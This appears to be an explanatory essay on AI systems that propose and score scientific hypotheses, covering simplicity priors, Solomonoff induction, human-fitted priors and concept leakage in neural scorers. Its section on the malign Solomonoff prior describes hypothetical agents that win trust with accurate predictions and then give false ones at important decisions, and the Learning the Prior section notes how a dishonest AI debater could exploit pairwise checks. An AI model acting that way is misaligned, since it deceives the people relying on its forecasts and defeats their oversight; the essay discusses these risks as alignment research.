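| Novel theories | Papers | 16% | 61% |

Reading the papers made almost no difference to the accurate theories, perhaps because these mostly stated what the field already expected. It made a large difference to the novel ones, although the 34 percent figure is based on only 34 laws. The model was also overconfident about its novel laws, giving them a 67 to 76 percent chance of being true. Jansen and colleagues point out that researchers often leave negative results unpublished, which makes contradictory evidence harder to find and probably makes all four groups look more accurate than they are.

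### Hypotheses confirmed by new experiments

Later papers can test a hypothesis only if somebody happened to study it. Running an experiment specifically to test the hypothesis is stronger. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, did this with ExperiGen, in which one language model proposes hypotheses and another designs and runs statistical tests on existing data. The first model can then use the results to refine its hypothesis.

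The statistical tests catch errors that a check of accuracy alone would miss. In a collection of speeches from the US Congress, an earlier method found that "I ask unanimous consent" was a sign of a Republican speaker. ExperiGen found the same pattern, but the effect vanished when it controlled for the session of Congress. Whichever party has the majority uses the phrase most, and 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the effect reversed.

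ExperiGen analyzed sign-up forms on a large consumer brand's website and produced the hypothesis that centered forms with a soft shadow attract more sign-ups. The company then randomly showed visitors either its existing design or a new one based on this hypothesis. The new design got about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the experiment compared two whole designs, so it doesn't show how much the centering or the shadow contributed.

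Five professors also reviewed 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about what makes arguments persuasive, and rated 88 percent of them novel. They thought most were worth pursuing, though Sengupta and colleagues give the share as 70 percent in one place and 76 percent in another. ExperiGen ran on Qwen3-32B, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Biologists have gone further toward automating the whole cycle. Eve, a robot scientist that once screened drugs with statistical models, now uses language models and automated reasoning. Eve proposes hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs the experiments and interprets the results with minimal human intervention, Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. Also in September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology.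 Some observers object to crediting the AI, since new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, lists several lab-confirmed AI findings but calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". A biological experiment is slow and expensive and usually settles only part of the question, so the quality of each proposal matters more than in mathematics, where a system can check a huge number of candidates at almost no cost.

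### How the loop goes wrong

A hypothesis can pass every test and still be vague. For one ARC puzzle, GPT-4's condensed hypothesis was to expand or duplicate the colored shapes "according to the specified pattern", without giving the pattern. The program written from it was still correct, because the model that wrote the program had also been given the examples and could infer the pattern from them. A simple way to expose vague hypotheses is to hide the examples from whatever applies the rule, as Qiu and colleagues did, so that the hypothesis has to contain all the information needed for a prediction.

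Other sentences are only partly vague. "Salt and shade affect wilting" names the right variables but would still be true if shade made wilting worse. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) warns that a hypothesis can involve the right variables and still have the wrong conditions, direction or size of effect. A judge who only checks for matching variables would miss these errors. The paper's benchmark therefore generates data from known causes, including some whose effect reverses in certain groups.

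A language model may also recall a hypothesis from its training instead of finding it in the data. One sign is that it can state the correct hypothesis without seeing any data. In HypoBench's artificial tasks about college admissions and shoe sales, models that saw no examples recovered more than half of the simplest hidden rules. Another sign is that it fails when the correct hypothesis contradicts common sense. When Liu and colleagues reversed the admissions rules, so that an F in math got a student in, the models could usually still find simple rules, but their average discovery rate on complex ones fell below 15 percent.

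Background knowledge is often useful, and a grower would benefit from a model whose training had covered salt. But it is a mistake to treat a recalled hypothesis as a discovery, or to count data as new support for it when the model's training text already described them. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric study, argues that researchers can judge a model's ability to generate hypotheses only if the test material hasn't leaked into its training. *Before the Action* (2026) tries to prevent this problem by reconstructing what people knew before a conclusion came out, and controlling for leaks.

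Lack of variety is easy to overlook because each hypothesis may look fine alone. When Jansen and colleagues repeatedly asked for theories on the same subject, soon almost all the ones written from memory were duplicates. Supplying papers to read reduced the duplication but didn't eliminate it. *HypoSpace* measures variety directly, using problems where several hypotheses fit the data equally well. It records how many of a model's proposals are valid, how many are distinct, and how much of the full set of valid answers the model finds.

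Duplicates can also distort the probabilities. Suppose a model proposes H1 in nine wordings and a rival hypothesis in one, and all ten sentences have the same prior and likelihood. A system that treats each sentence as a separate hypothesis gives H1 a posterior of 0.9, although neither the prior nor the data favor it. To avoid this, the system has to recognize that the nine sentences make the same claim. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose ordinary language models over reasoning models partly because they wanted many plausible proposals, whereas training pushes reasoning models toward a single best answer.

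The last failure is adding exceptions to a rule, as the grower did with "and so does tray 9". Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to patch a failing rule this way instead of starting again. In one puzzle, it first proposed "remove the value 2", then changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained a 6 and 2 otherwise. With each round the rule gets longer and fits more of the examples, but it does no better on new cases. If the first idea was completely wrong, the patches never lead to the right one.

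Errors in the data make this worse. When Qiu and colleagues changed one or two numbers in one of the eight examples, GPT-4 solved substantially fewer of the list puzzles. Warning it that some examples might be wrong helped only partly. People also did worse with the bad example, but their performance fell less. A loop that stops only when every example fits encourages the model to write an exception for the bad one.

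## Deciding how much to favour simple hypotheses

A designer can discourage a model from patching its rules with exceptions by charging for length. The usual way is to halve a hypothesis's prior weight for every extra bit it takes to write down:

P(H) ∝ 2⁻ᴸ

where L is the description length of H in bits. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits more than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The Scientist AI proposals use a prior of this kind.

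### Pricing the trays

Suppose the grower's language has four possible conditions: salted, unsalted, shaded and unshaded. Picking one of four takes 2 bits, so H2 ("unshaded trays wilt") and H3 ("salted trays wilt") take 2 bits each, and H1 ("salted, unshaded trays wilt") takes 4. Because H1 is 2 bits longer, it starts with a quarter of the weight of H2 or H3. The likelihoods favour H1 by 81 to 1, so the final weights are in the ratio 81:4:4. H1's posterior is 81/89, or about 0.91, compared with 0.98 when all three hypotheses started equal.

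Small decisions about the code change this figure. For example, the count above includes no bits to mark where a hypothesis ends. If the grower adds one bit after each condition to show whether another follows, H1 takes 6 bits and its rivals take 3, and H1's posterior falls to 0.84.

Statisticians often do this calculation as an exercise in compression. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. Its simplest form is the two-part code, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, defines as choosing the hypothesis H that minimizes

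L(H) + L(D | H)

The second term is the number of bits it takes to describe the data D with the help of H. For a hypothesis that gives probabilities, this is −log₂ P(D | H), so the shortest total description belongs to the hypothesis with the largest prior times likelihood. For the twelve trays, the totals are:

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
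| None (one bit per tray) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| H1 | 4 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| H2 | 2 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| H3 | 2 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| H1 with an exception for the odd tray | 7.6 | 1.8 | 9.4 |

H2 and H3 do worse than a plain list of which trays wilted. The last row is H1 with a patch that makes it fit every tray. Naming one tray out of twelve takes 3.6 bits, and getting that tray right saves 3.2, so under this prior H1 is better without the patch, but by less than half a bit. If the odd tray had been one of eight, naming it would have taken 3 bits and the patched version would have been better. Choosing the patched version would do little harm to predictions, because H1 gives the same predictions for new trays with or without the patch.

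In this code, a wrong prediction adds 3.2 bits and an extra condition adds 2, whereas the rule learner MaxSynth weights the two equally. The 3.2 bits depend on the probabilities the grower chose, 0.9 and 0.1. With 0.7 and 0.3, an error adds only 1.2 bits, and H1 ends with a posterior of 0.40, barely ahead of its rivals at 0.30 each.

### Exposed trays and grue emeralds

Now the grower adds the word "exposed" to the language, meaning "salted and unshaded". H1 becomes "exposed trays wilt". All three hypotheses need one condition, so they start with equal weight and H1 returns to 0.98, even though the trays and the meaning of H1 haven't changed. If the theory had to include the definition of "exposed", the word would no longer shorten it, though it would shorten a larger theory that used the word many times.

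In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to describe things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald anyone has seen is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first predicts that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue.

Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the language. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions two colours and a time. But suppose the basic words of another language are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" describes things that are blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. In that language "green" needs the longer definition, "grue if already observed, and bleen otherwise". A prior based on length therefore ranks the two hypotheses in opposite orders in the two languages,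 and length can't determine which language to use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from experience requires separating the predicates that people can safely extend to new cases from those they can't. Goodman proposed trusting the predicates that people have often used to make predictions in the past. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Designers mostly follow Goodman's advice anyway, by giving a learner the vocabulary that specialists already use. The learner's prior then depends on those specialists' past judgments about which things belong together.

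### Solomonoff's prior and its constant

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to cover any hypothesis a computer could express. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains it for data in the form of a string b of zeros and ones. Take a universal machine U, which can run any program. The weight of b is

λ(b) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that makes U print a string starting with b

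The sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. Roughly, λ(b) is the chance that U would print b if someone chose each bit of its program by flipping a coin. To predict the next bit, one compares the weight of b followed by 0 with the weight of b followed by 1. If b is ten zeros, for instance, another zero looks likely, because a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines of Python and one that switches to ones takes several more.

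Neth points out that which program is shorter depends on the machine. On a "gruesome" machine, whose basic operations suit the switching program, that program is shorter, so favouring short programs means predicting that the next bit is a one.

The usual defense is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given data set differ by at most a constant c, which is the same for every data set. This is because one can write an interpreter for language B in language A. Any B program then runs in A with the interpreter placed in front of it, so moving to A adds at most the interpreter's length. The same holds in the other direction.

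With a very long record, c becomes negligible. A gruesome machine can give "switch after ten zeros" a short program and therefore a large weight, but the weights can't add up to more than one, so it can't do this for every switching point. As more zeros arrive, they rule out one switching program after another, and the predictions of different machines converge.

But c can be far larger than a small data set. The grower's whole record of wilting is 12 bits, while an interpreter of 10,000 bits would be compact. With an interpreter of that size, a hypothesis's weight could differ between two languages by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Grünwald says we can learn little from the theorem about samples of practical size, where the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

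Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute, since no program can find the shortest description of every data set, so anyone who wants to use it needs an approximation. Neth argues that this undoes the defense, because different computable approximations don't always converge, however much data they get. The reassurance about language holds for the ideal prior but can fail for these approximations, so the choice of language is still a substantive decision for anyone building a real system.

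Grünwald recommends working with a restricted language, such as the set of all polynomials, in which software can always find the shortest description. The method then misses any regularity the language can't express. Even with a restricted language, a hypothesis may be long in one code and short in another, so Grünwald warns that the procedure could become arbitrary. Rissanen's early remedy was to pick the code that keeps the total description as short as possible in the worst case.

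### Does simplicity deserve the weight?

In his notebook entry *Occam's Razor* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi agrees that nearly everyone prefers simple theories but doubts there is any good reason to. Some preference for short hypotheses is unavoidable because prior probabilities add up to one. At most a million hypotheses can have a prior of one in a million or more, so in any language nearly all the long ones must have less. But this is equally true in a language that replaces "green" and "blue" with "grue" and "bleen", so it gives us no reason to think the true hypothesis is short in our own language.

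Grünwald defends the principle more modestly. Minimum description length guards against overfitting, which happens when a flexible hypothesis matches the accidents of a small sample and then predicts new cases badly. The method doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true. Avoiding overfitting is a good reason to use a simplicity prior for prediction, but a weaker reason to read the resulting 0.91 as the chance that H1 is true.

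### Short sentences that say a lot

Some systems that state hypotheses in English measure simplicity by counting words. In the essay *Occam's Razor*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls Robert Heinlein's reply to people who want the simplest explanation: "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short because its readers already know what a lady is, what wanting is, and what witches supposedly do. A program that had to model all this from nothing would be very long.

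"A witch did it" also fails to compress the data. It doesn't predict which trays will wilt, so the grower still needs 12 bits to list them. Adding "and she hates salted, unshaded trays" reduces that to 5 bits, but only because the addition restates H1.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio regards the reliance on shared knowledge as partly an advantage. Known theories would have short descriptions because a machine could cite them by reference, for example by naming a Wikipedia entry. They would therefore start with more weight than new theories, and the system would be less likely to overlook an explanation that people had already thought of. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so a citation takes about 23 bits. Bad theories that have an article, such as astrology, can be cited just as briefly, and Bengio relies on the data to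 eliminate them. A new theory can overcome its lower starting weight only by predicting better over many observations.

A designer could instead use the probability that a language model gives to a sentence. This has some appeal because a model will usually give a low probability to a bizarre claim, even a short one. But this probability also depends on how often people say such things. A saying about planting by the moon might well get a higher probability than a sentence stating the exact salt level at which seedlings wilt, although the second is no more complicated.

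Paraphrases lower a claim's weight here, although they can inflate it in a pool of proposals. If people express one claim in eight equally common ways, each wording gets only an eighth of the claim's probability, a 3-bit penalty relative to an equally probable claim with a single standard wording.

### Priors fitted to people

Psychologists have tried to find out which prior people use. In the 2008 model of category learning by Noah Goodman and colleagues, a grammar builds logical rules through a series of random choices, such as which attribute to use and whether to add another condition. Longer rules require more choices, so they are less probable. The model also averages over different settings of the grammar, which favours rules that reuse the same parts. The researchers adjusted only one number, the tolerance for exceptions, to match people's judgments, so the good fit is some evidence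 that people favour short rules in roughly this way.

Ellis's system for English hypotheses learns its prior from people more directly. An existing network turns each phrase into a vector, and software adjusts the weights on the vector's entries until the system's judgments resemble people's. This can capture how much more natural people find some phrases than others of the same length. The phrases remain readable, but a reader can't inspect the reasons for favouring one over another, because those reasons are now encoded in the weights.

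A fitted prior is the right choice for predicting what people will conclude, but it is riskier for science, because the hypotheses people find natural can be wrong. Astronomers found circular motion natural for some two thousand years before Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses.

### Does training on text favor the truth?

Training a language model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text. Correct answers to arithmetic problems all follow from a few rules, while random mistakes have to be memorized one at a time. A model trained to compress might therefore come to favor the correct answers, even if its training text contains just as many wrong ones.

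Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability the model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50 percent of the combined probability.

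| How the wrong solutions arose | Model size (parameters) | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 86 million | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule for each type of problem | 86 million | 48.8% |
| False multiplication rule with 1 stored number | 86 million | 55.6% |
| False multiplication rule with 64 stored numbers | 86 million | 51.3% |
| Random choice from about 17 errors | 474 million | 54.9% |
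| Choice of error determined by one visible digit | 474 million | 43.4% |

The first two rows fit the argument. The model somewhat favored correct solutions over random errors, but did not favor them over a consistent false system. Its score against the false system fell below 50 percent mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. On the same problems, models with 26 million parameters or fewer did not favor correct solutions even over random errors.

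The next two rows are evidence against it. A false rule that stores 64 numbers has a longer description than a rule that stores one, so a compressor should disfavor it more, but the correct solution's share didn't rise. Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier claim that the preference depends on description length, and now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they measured. Predictability seems to matter more. When the model could learn from the problem which error would appear, the correct solution's share fell below half, though the correct solution still beat that error when Krestnikov compared only those two. The low share might mean that the model favored the false system, or only that it was less sure of the correct answer.

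The withdrawn claim rested partly on the same splitting of probability that affects paraphrases. Krestnikov had originally compared each correct solution with a single wrong one. When the training text used two false rules instead of one, the correct solution's success rate in these comparisons rose from 47 to 79 percent, but its share of the total probability stayed at about 48 percent. The success rate rose because the two false rules divided the probability of a wrong solution between them.

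Frequency had a large effect. When solutions from a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they preferred it in 90 percent. These are small models trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. Still, the results give a designer no reason to expect a language model to assign a low prior to a common, internally consistent falsehood.

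### Hidden agents in short programs

One strange objection to simplicity priors starts from the fact that a very short program can have very complicated consequences. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this argument, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano first made. Solomonoff's prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a program that simulates a universe can count as simple. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off depending on their neighbors. Its rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would also cover a starting pattern from which intelligent life could evolve and a way to read predictions from one of the cells.

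Suppose beings in that universe learned that someone elsewhere was using a simplicity prior to make decisions. They could make their cell display accurate predictions of that person's observations, so that the program gained weight as the data came in. Then, when the person faced an important decision, the beings could display a false prediction that served their own ends. A direct simulation of the person's universe would need many bits to specify where in it the observations come from. The beings' program would need fewer, because they only care about places where someone is making important decisions. Reading the program wouldn't reveal their plan. A person can learn the rules of the Game of Life in a minute, but no general method can determine what a given pattern will eventually produce.

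Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer. Even 10 extra bits of instructions would divide its prior by 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits. This argument works against a theory with an agenda written into it. But Xu had already answered the argument for the case above, where the program contains only the laws of a universe and the agenda comes from beings who evolve there.

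Bengio and colleagues' stronger reply is that the Scientist AI's network has limited computing power. Any of it used to work out the plans of imaginary beings would make predictions worse elsewhere, so the theory involving those beings would lose weight. Christiano's argument depends on ignoring running time, which no real system can do. Bengio and colleagues still say that the threat needs more research.

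A limit on running time has its own drawback, because it would usually also exclude a full simulation of our own universe, as one commenter notes below Cole Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Another replies that this is acceptable, since most of science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that take less computation.

Wyeth used to think the argument was wrong, and now considers it coherent but unlikely to matter in practice. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and Wyeth thinks this could lead it to give too much weight to hypotheses involving the beings. But for this to matter, their universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enormous computing power. The beings would also have to care a great deal about influencing other universes,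 and perhaps coordinate with rivals attempting the same thing. Even then, these hypotheses would lose weight over time as the predicted interventions failed to happen.

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi contends that the argument hardly depends on Solomonoff's prior and that a more general version works without it. If he is right, a designer couldn't remove the problem just by measuring simplicity differently.

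## Scoring hypotheses when the scorer is a neural network

Whatever the prior, a scorer must also compute each hypothesis's likelihood. People who read the winning hypothesis rely on that scorer having applied the words in the same sense they do.

H3 is "salted trays wilt", but one salted tray stood in the shade and stayed upright. A proof procedure derives that the tray should have wilted and counts an error, and anyone can repeat the derivation by hand. A program returns a 0.9 chance of wilting, which gives the actual outcome a chance of 0.1, and anyone can find the line of code responsible. A person who hears the sentence might put the chance of wilting at 0.7 or 0.95. People are slow and they disagree, but we can ask them what they took the sentence to mean.

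A neural network takes the sentence and a description of the tray and returns a score almost at once. It can do this millions of times, even for sentences that nobody knows how to turn into code. But a reader can't follow how it got from the sentence to the score.

The Scientist AI would probably need a scorer of this kind. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine, the same network that answers users' questions, to estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. If neither the grower's notes nor a theory about salt and shade included watering, for example, an exact likelihood would involve too many possibilities to add up, as in the wet grass example. The Predictor in the 2026 design likewise evaluates the Explainer's statements itself.

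The network's weaknesses then affect which theories score well. According to Bengio and colleagues, a very detailed theory often gives high probability to only a few outcomes, and a network that can't work out which ones will underestimate the theory's likelihood. They consider this an advantage, as in the earlier case of chemistry and quantum physics. But a correct theory that the network is bad at using would also get a low posterior, and a reader would see only that posterior, not the reason for it.

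Bengio and colleagues propose putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and using more computation to reduce its errors. That should help with calculation errors. It helps less if the network misinterprets the sentence, because it can then give a precise probability for the wrong claim.

### A misread hypothesis

Suppose the network treats "salted trays wilt" as if it said "salted trays wilt in the light". Perhaps nearly everything in its training text about salt damage concerned plants in full sun. H3 then gets the same likelihood as H1, "salted, unshaded trays wilt". With the prior that charges 2 bits per condition, the results are:

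| Hypothesis | Relative prior | Relative likelihood, read correctly | Posterior | Relative likelihood from the network | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, salted and unshaded | 1 | 81 | 0.91 | 81 | 0.20 |
| H2, unshaded | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.01 |
| H3, salted | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 81 | 0.79 |

H3 scores highest because its prior depends on its wording, while its likelihood depends on how the network interprets it. Stating the condition about light would lower the log prior by 2 bits, but H3 avoids this penalty because the network applies the condition without its being stated. A search through thousands of sentences will therefore tend to select short ones that fit the data because the network misreads them.

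A reader who trusts the words and the posteriors would give a new salted, shaded tray a 0.73 chance of wilting. The system predicts 0.10, which is the better forecast, since both trays of this kind stayed upright. Checking its predictions against new trays would therefore only increase people's confidence in the system. The harm comes when someone acts on the wording of H3. A grower who believes it might throw out the salty compost, even though moving the trays into the shade would have been enough.

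The misreading also makes the faithfulness test described earlier misleading. If someone replaced H1 with H3, the prediction for a salted, shaded tray would stay at 0.10. An auditor might conclude that the system ignores its hypotheses, when in fact it uses them but misreads one.

With twelve trays, the grower can compare H3 with the notes by hand and see that it gets three trays wrong, but nobody could do that for ten million records.

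### Learning the Prior

One way to prevent this is to define the likelihood by what human readers would conclude from the words. Paul Christiano proposed a scheme like this, called Learning the Prior. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version using photographs of dogs.

Suppose people have labeled a set of photographs by dog breed, and every husky in the set is standing on snow. They want labels for a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky". This rule fits the labeled photographs perfectly and fails for huskies on grass. People would find it absurd, but nothing in the network's training rules it out.

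Imitative generalisation instead searches for a text, z, that explains how to label the photographs. It might include the sentence "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf." The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various texts are. They also judge how likely a label is for a given photograph, assuming that a given text is true. Since people find it hard to state such probabilities, they mostly compare pairs.
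2. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, because people can't judge every text and photograph themselves.
3. Software searches for the text that maximizes log Prior(z) + the sum of log P(y | x, z) over the labeled photographs, where x is a photograph and y is its label. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people supply new judgments and the networks train on them.
4. People use the best text to label a random sample of the second set, and a final network learns to imitate them on the rest.

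The formula in step 3 is the logarithm of the product of the prior and the likelihood, so the search is for the text with the highest posterior probability. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that this yields a single best text, although Christiano wanted z to represent a full range of uncertainty.

People work out how a lesson learned on snow applies to grass, and the networks only have to imitate them on cases like the ones they trained on. The scheme would also correct the misreading of H3. People told that salted trays wilt would expect a salted, shaded tray to wilt, so a good imitator would give H3 a low likelihood. Without the new judgments in step 3, the search could settle on a text that the imitator misreads.

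### A text too long to judge

Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. One difficulty is that z might have to be enormous, because writing down everything a vision network has learned about images would take an extremely long text. Dogs are also an easy case, because people are good at seeing. It is much less clear how to write usable instructions about protein folding.

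Length is less of a problem when people use z than when they judge it. To label one photograph, a person needs only the passages about similar dogs. An AI system could find these, or two systems could debate the label and quote them. But to judge z, people must assign a prior to the whole text, and that prior depends on how the statements are related. Suppose z contains a thousand statements, each with a 0.99 chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000 if they are independent, but 0.99 if they all restate one claim.

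A judge therefore has to know how the statements are related. In *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022), Geoffrey Irving describes four slightly different sentences about huskies resembling wolves. If each has a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is still about 0.9. Adding "Tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers it to about 0.8. A network that generates hypotheses could also produce a long series of statements that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with no obvious boundary between claims.

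Rohin Shah suggested having two AI debaters repeatedly split z in half until they disagree about a single sentence, which a person could then judge. Irving doubted this would work, because the person would have to judge the sentence in light of everything else in z. Checking the statements in pairs isn't enough either, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. Any two of the claims "the roll is 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with the same probability. If the last claim is changed to "2 or 3", every pair still has a probability of 1/4, but all three can't be true at once. A dishonest debater could exploit this by quoting only the pairs.

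Barnes also considers making z a neural network with written labels on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". This would be shorter than a text, because people could use an ear detector without an explanation of how it works. But someone could label a part that detects snow "husky detector", and the network would fit the labeled photographs just as well. Barnes hopes that people would catch this when judging the prior, because they would see the "husky detector" responding without any input from the parts for ears, tail or coat, though they could see this only if those parts were labeled correctly.

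Christiano later thought z would have to reflect the structure of the neural network it competes with, and Irving thought z would probably be the network's weights. Either kind of z would lack much of the readability that made the scheme attractive. In 2021 Barnes said they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work.

These objections are much weaker for short hypotheses. A person can judge the whole of "salted trays wilt", and language models have made searching for candidate texts far easier than it was in 2021. A designer could therefore use human judgments to train and test a scorer for short hypotheses without solving the problem of a book-length z.

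### Concept leakage

Experiments on concept bottleneck models, which predict from the values a network gives to named concepts, show that those values can also contain other information. Researchers call this concept leakage. In the tray example, leakage would occur if the network's value for "salted" also reflected whether the tray was in the light.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the images and trained a network to give the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two probabilities. Since no image showed a 4 or a 5, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. The probability given for a 4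 depends on how much the image resembles a 4, so it carries some information about the image's shape. The first network wasn't trained on odd and even digits, so it can't have learned to encode the answer in its probabilities.

Even meaningless concepts can leak information. The researchers divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by arbitrary mathematical rules and treated each rule as a concept. With 100 such concepts, a network could tell odd digits from even ones with 92 percent accuracy when given the predicted probabilities, and 78 percent when given the true yes-or-no values. Restricting concepts to yes or no therefore reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

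A third experiment is closest to the misread H3. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the bottleneck had slots for only two of them. An ordinary network given the true values of those two properties was right 75 percent of the time. The bottleneck model, which learned the concepts and the task together, was right more than 90 percent of the time. Its values for the two named properties also carried information about the missing one. Adding an unnamed slot to the bottleneck didn't fix this, because the missing property didn't reliably end up there.

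How much information leaks can depend on minor engineering choices. In another test, accuracy was 74.5 percent with true concept labels and 95.9 percent with a network's concept scores. Forcing those scores to lie between 0 and 1 lowered the second figure to 89.5 percent. Because the concepts and the data were the same, Mahinpei and colleagues warn against treating such a figure as evidence of how the concepts relate to the task. The same caution applies to a likelihood from a neural network, which may partly reflect the network's design.

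Leakage can also be informative. If a network's concept scores predict much better than the true concepts do, the vocabulary is probably missing something, and an expert may be able to work out what.

### Measuring leakage

Under a common definition, a concept leaks if the network's value for it carries more information about the answer than the true value does. The trays allow a rough test. Predicting that salted trays wilt and the others don't is right for 9 of the 12. If predictions from the network's "salted" score are right for 11, the score must contain information besides whether the tray was salted.

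*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns this comparison into a score, and adds a second score for the information that one concept's value carries about other concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a similar measure, mainly on artificial data. It detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on the software used to estimate the information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more direct method, which ranks concepts by how closely their true values are related to the answer, then tries to predict the answer from the least related ones. Those concepts are leaking if the network's values for them predict the answer better than their true values do.

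In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026), Park randomly reassigned the concept labels among the training images, so that an image of a truck might have the labels for a rose, and retrained several models. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which was 1 percent on a dataset with 100 kinds of object.

When the labels were scrambled, a model with yes-or-no concepts fell from 62 percent accuracy to 1 percent, as it should. A "label-free" model, which gets its concepts from a language model and its labels from a network that matches images to text, scored 65.3 percent with scrambled labels, about the same as with the correct ones. Its accuracy therefore barely depends on the concepts it displays, even though anyone can read them. When Park supplied the true value of every concept, the yes-or-no model improved to 75 percent and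 the label-free model got much worse.

Park's test shows what a type of model can do without meaningful concepts. Because it involves retraining, it doesn't show whether the concepts in the original model match their names. A yes-or-no concept called "black wings" that consistently tracked dark backgrounds could pass the test.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, which makes a model designed to prevent leakage less accurate. With only 22 concepts for identifying bird species, one such model scored 47.6 percent, while a model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed channels scored 73.3 percent.

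The second model trained partly on cases where the true concept values replaced its own, which taught it to respond to corrections. It recognized the named concepts about as well as the strict model did. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the strict model's top five, compared with 2.0 without this training. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a leaky model can use concepts much as a strict one does, and that both give only partial explanations when the list of concepts is incomplete.

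This argument works well for a bird classifier, especially one that keeps its unnamed channels separate from its concepts, but not for a network that scores hypotheses. In a classifier, leakage means that the named concepts explain only part of an answer, while in a scorer it can rank the wrong hypothesis first, as it did with H3.

### Checking the scorer

The most direct check is to run the hypothesis as code. A program for "salted trays wilt" gives both salted, shaded trays a 0.9 chance of wilting, and its likelihood for the twelve trays is 81 times lower than the network's. That gap would reveal the network's misreading. Whoever writes the program shouldn't see the outcomes first, as in the test for vague hypotheses. If the writer still adds a condition about light, a reader can see it in the code. This check doesn't work for a hypothesis like "arguments persuade people when they sound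 sincere", because no simple program can recognize sincerity.

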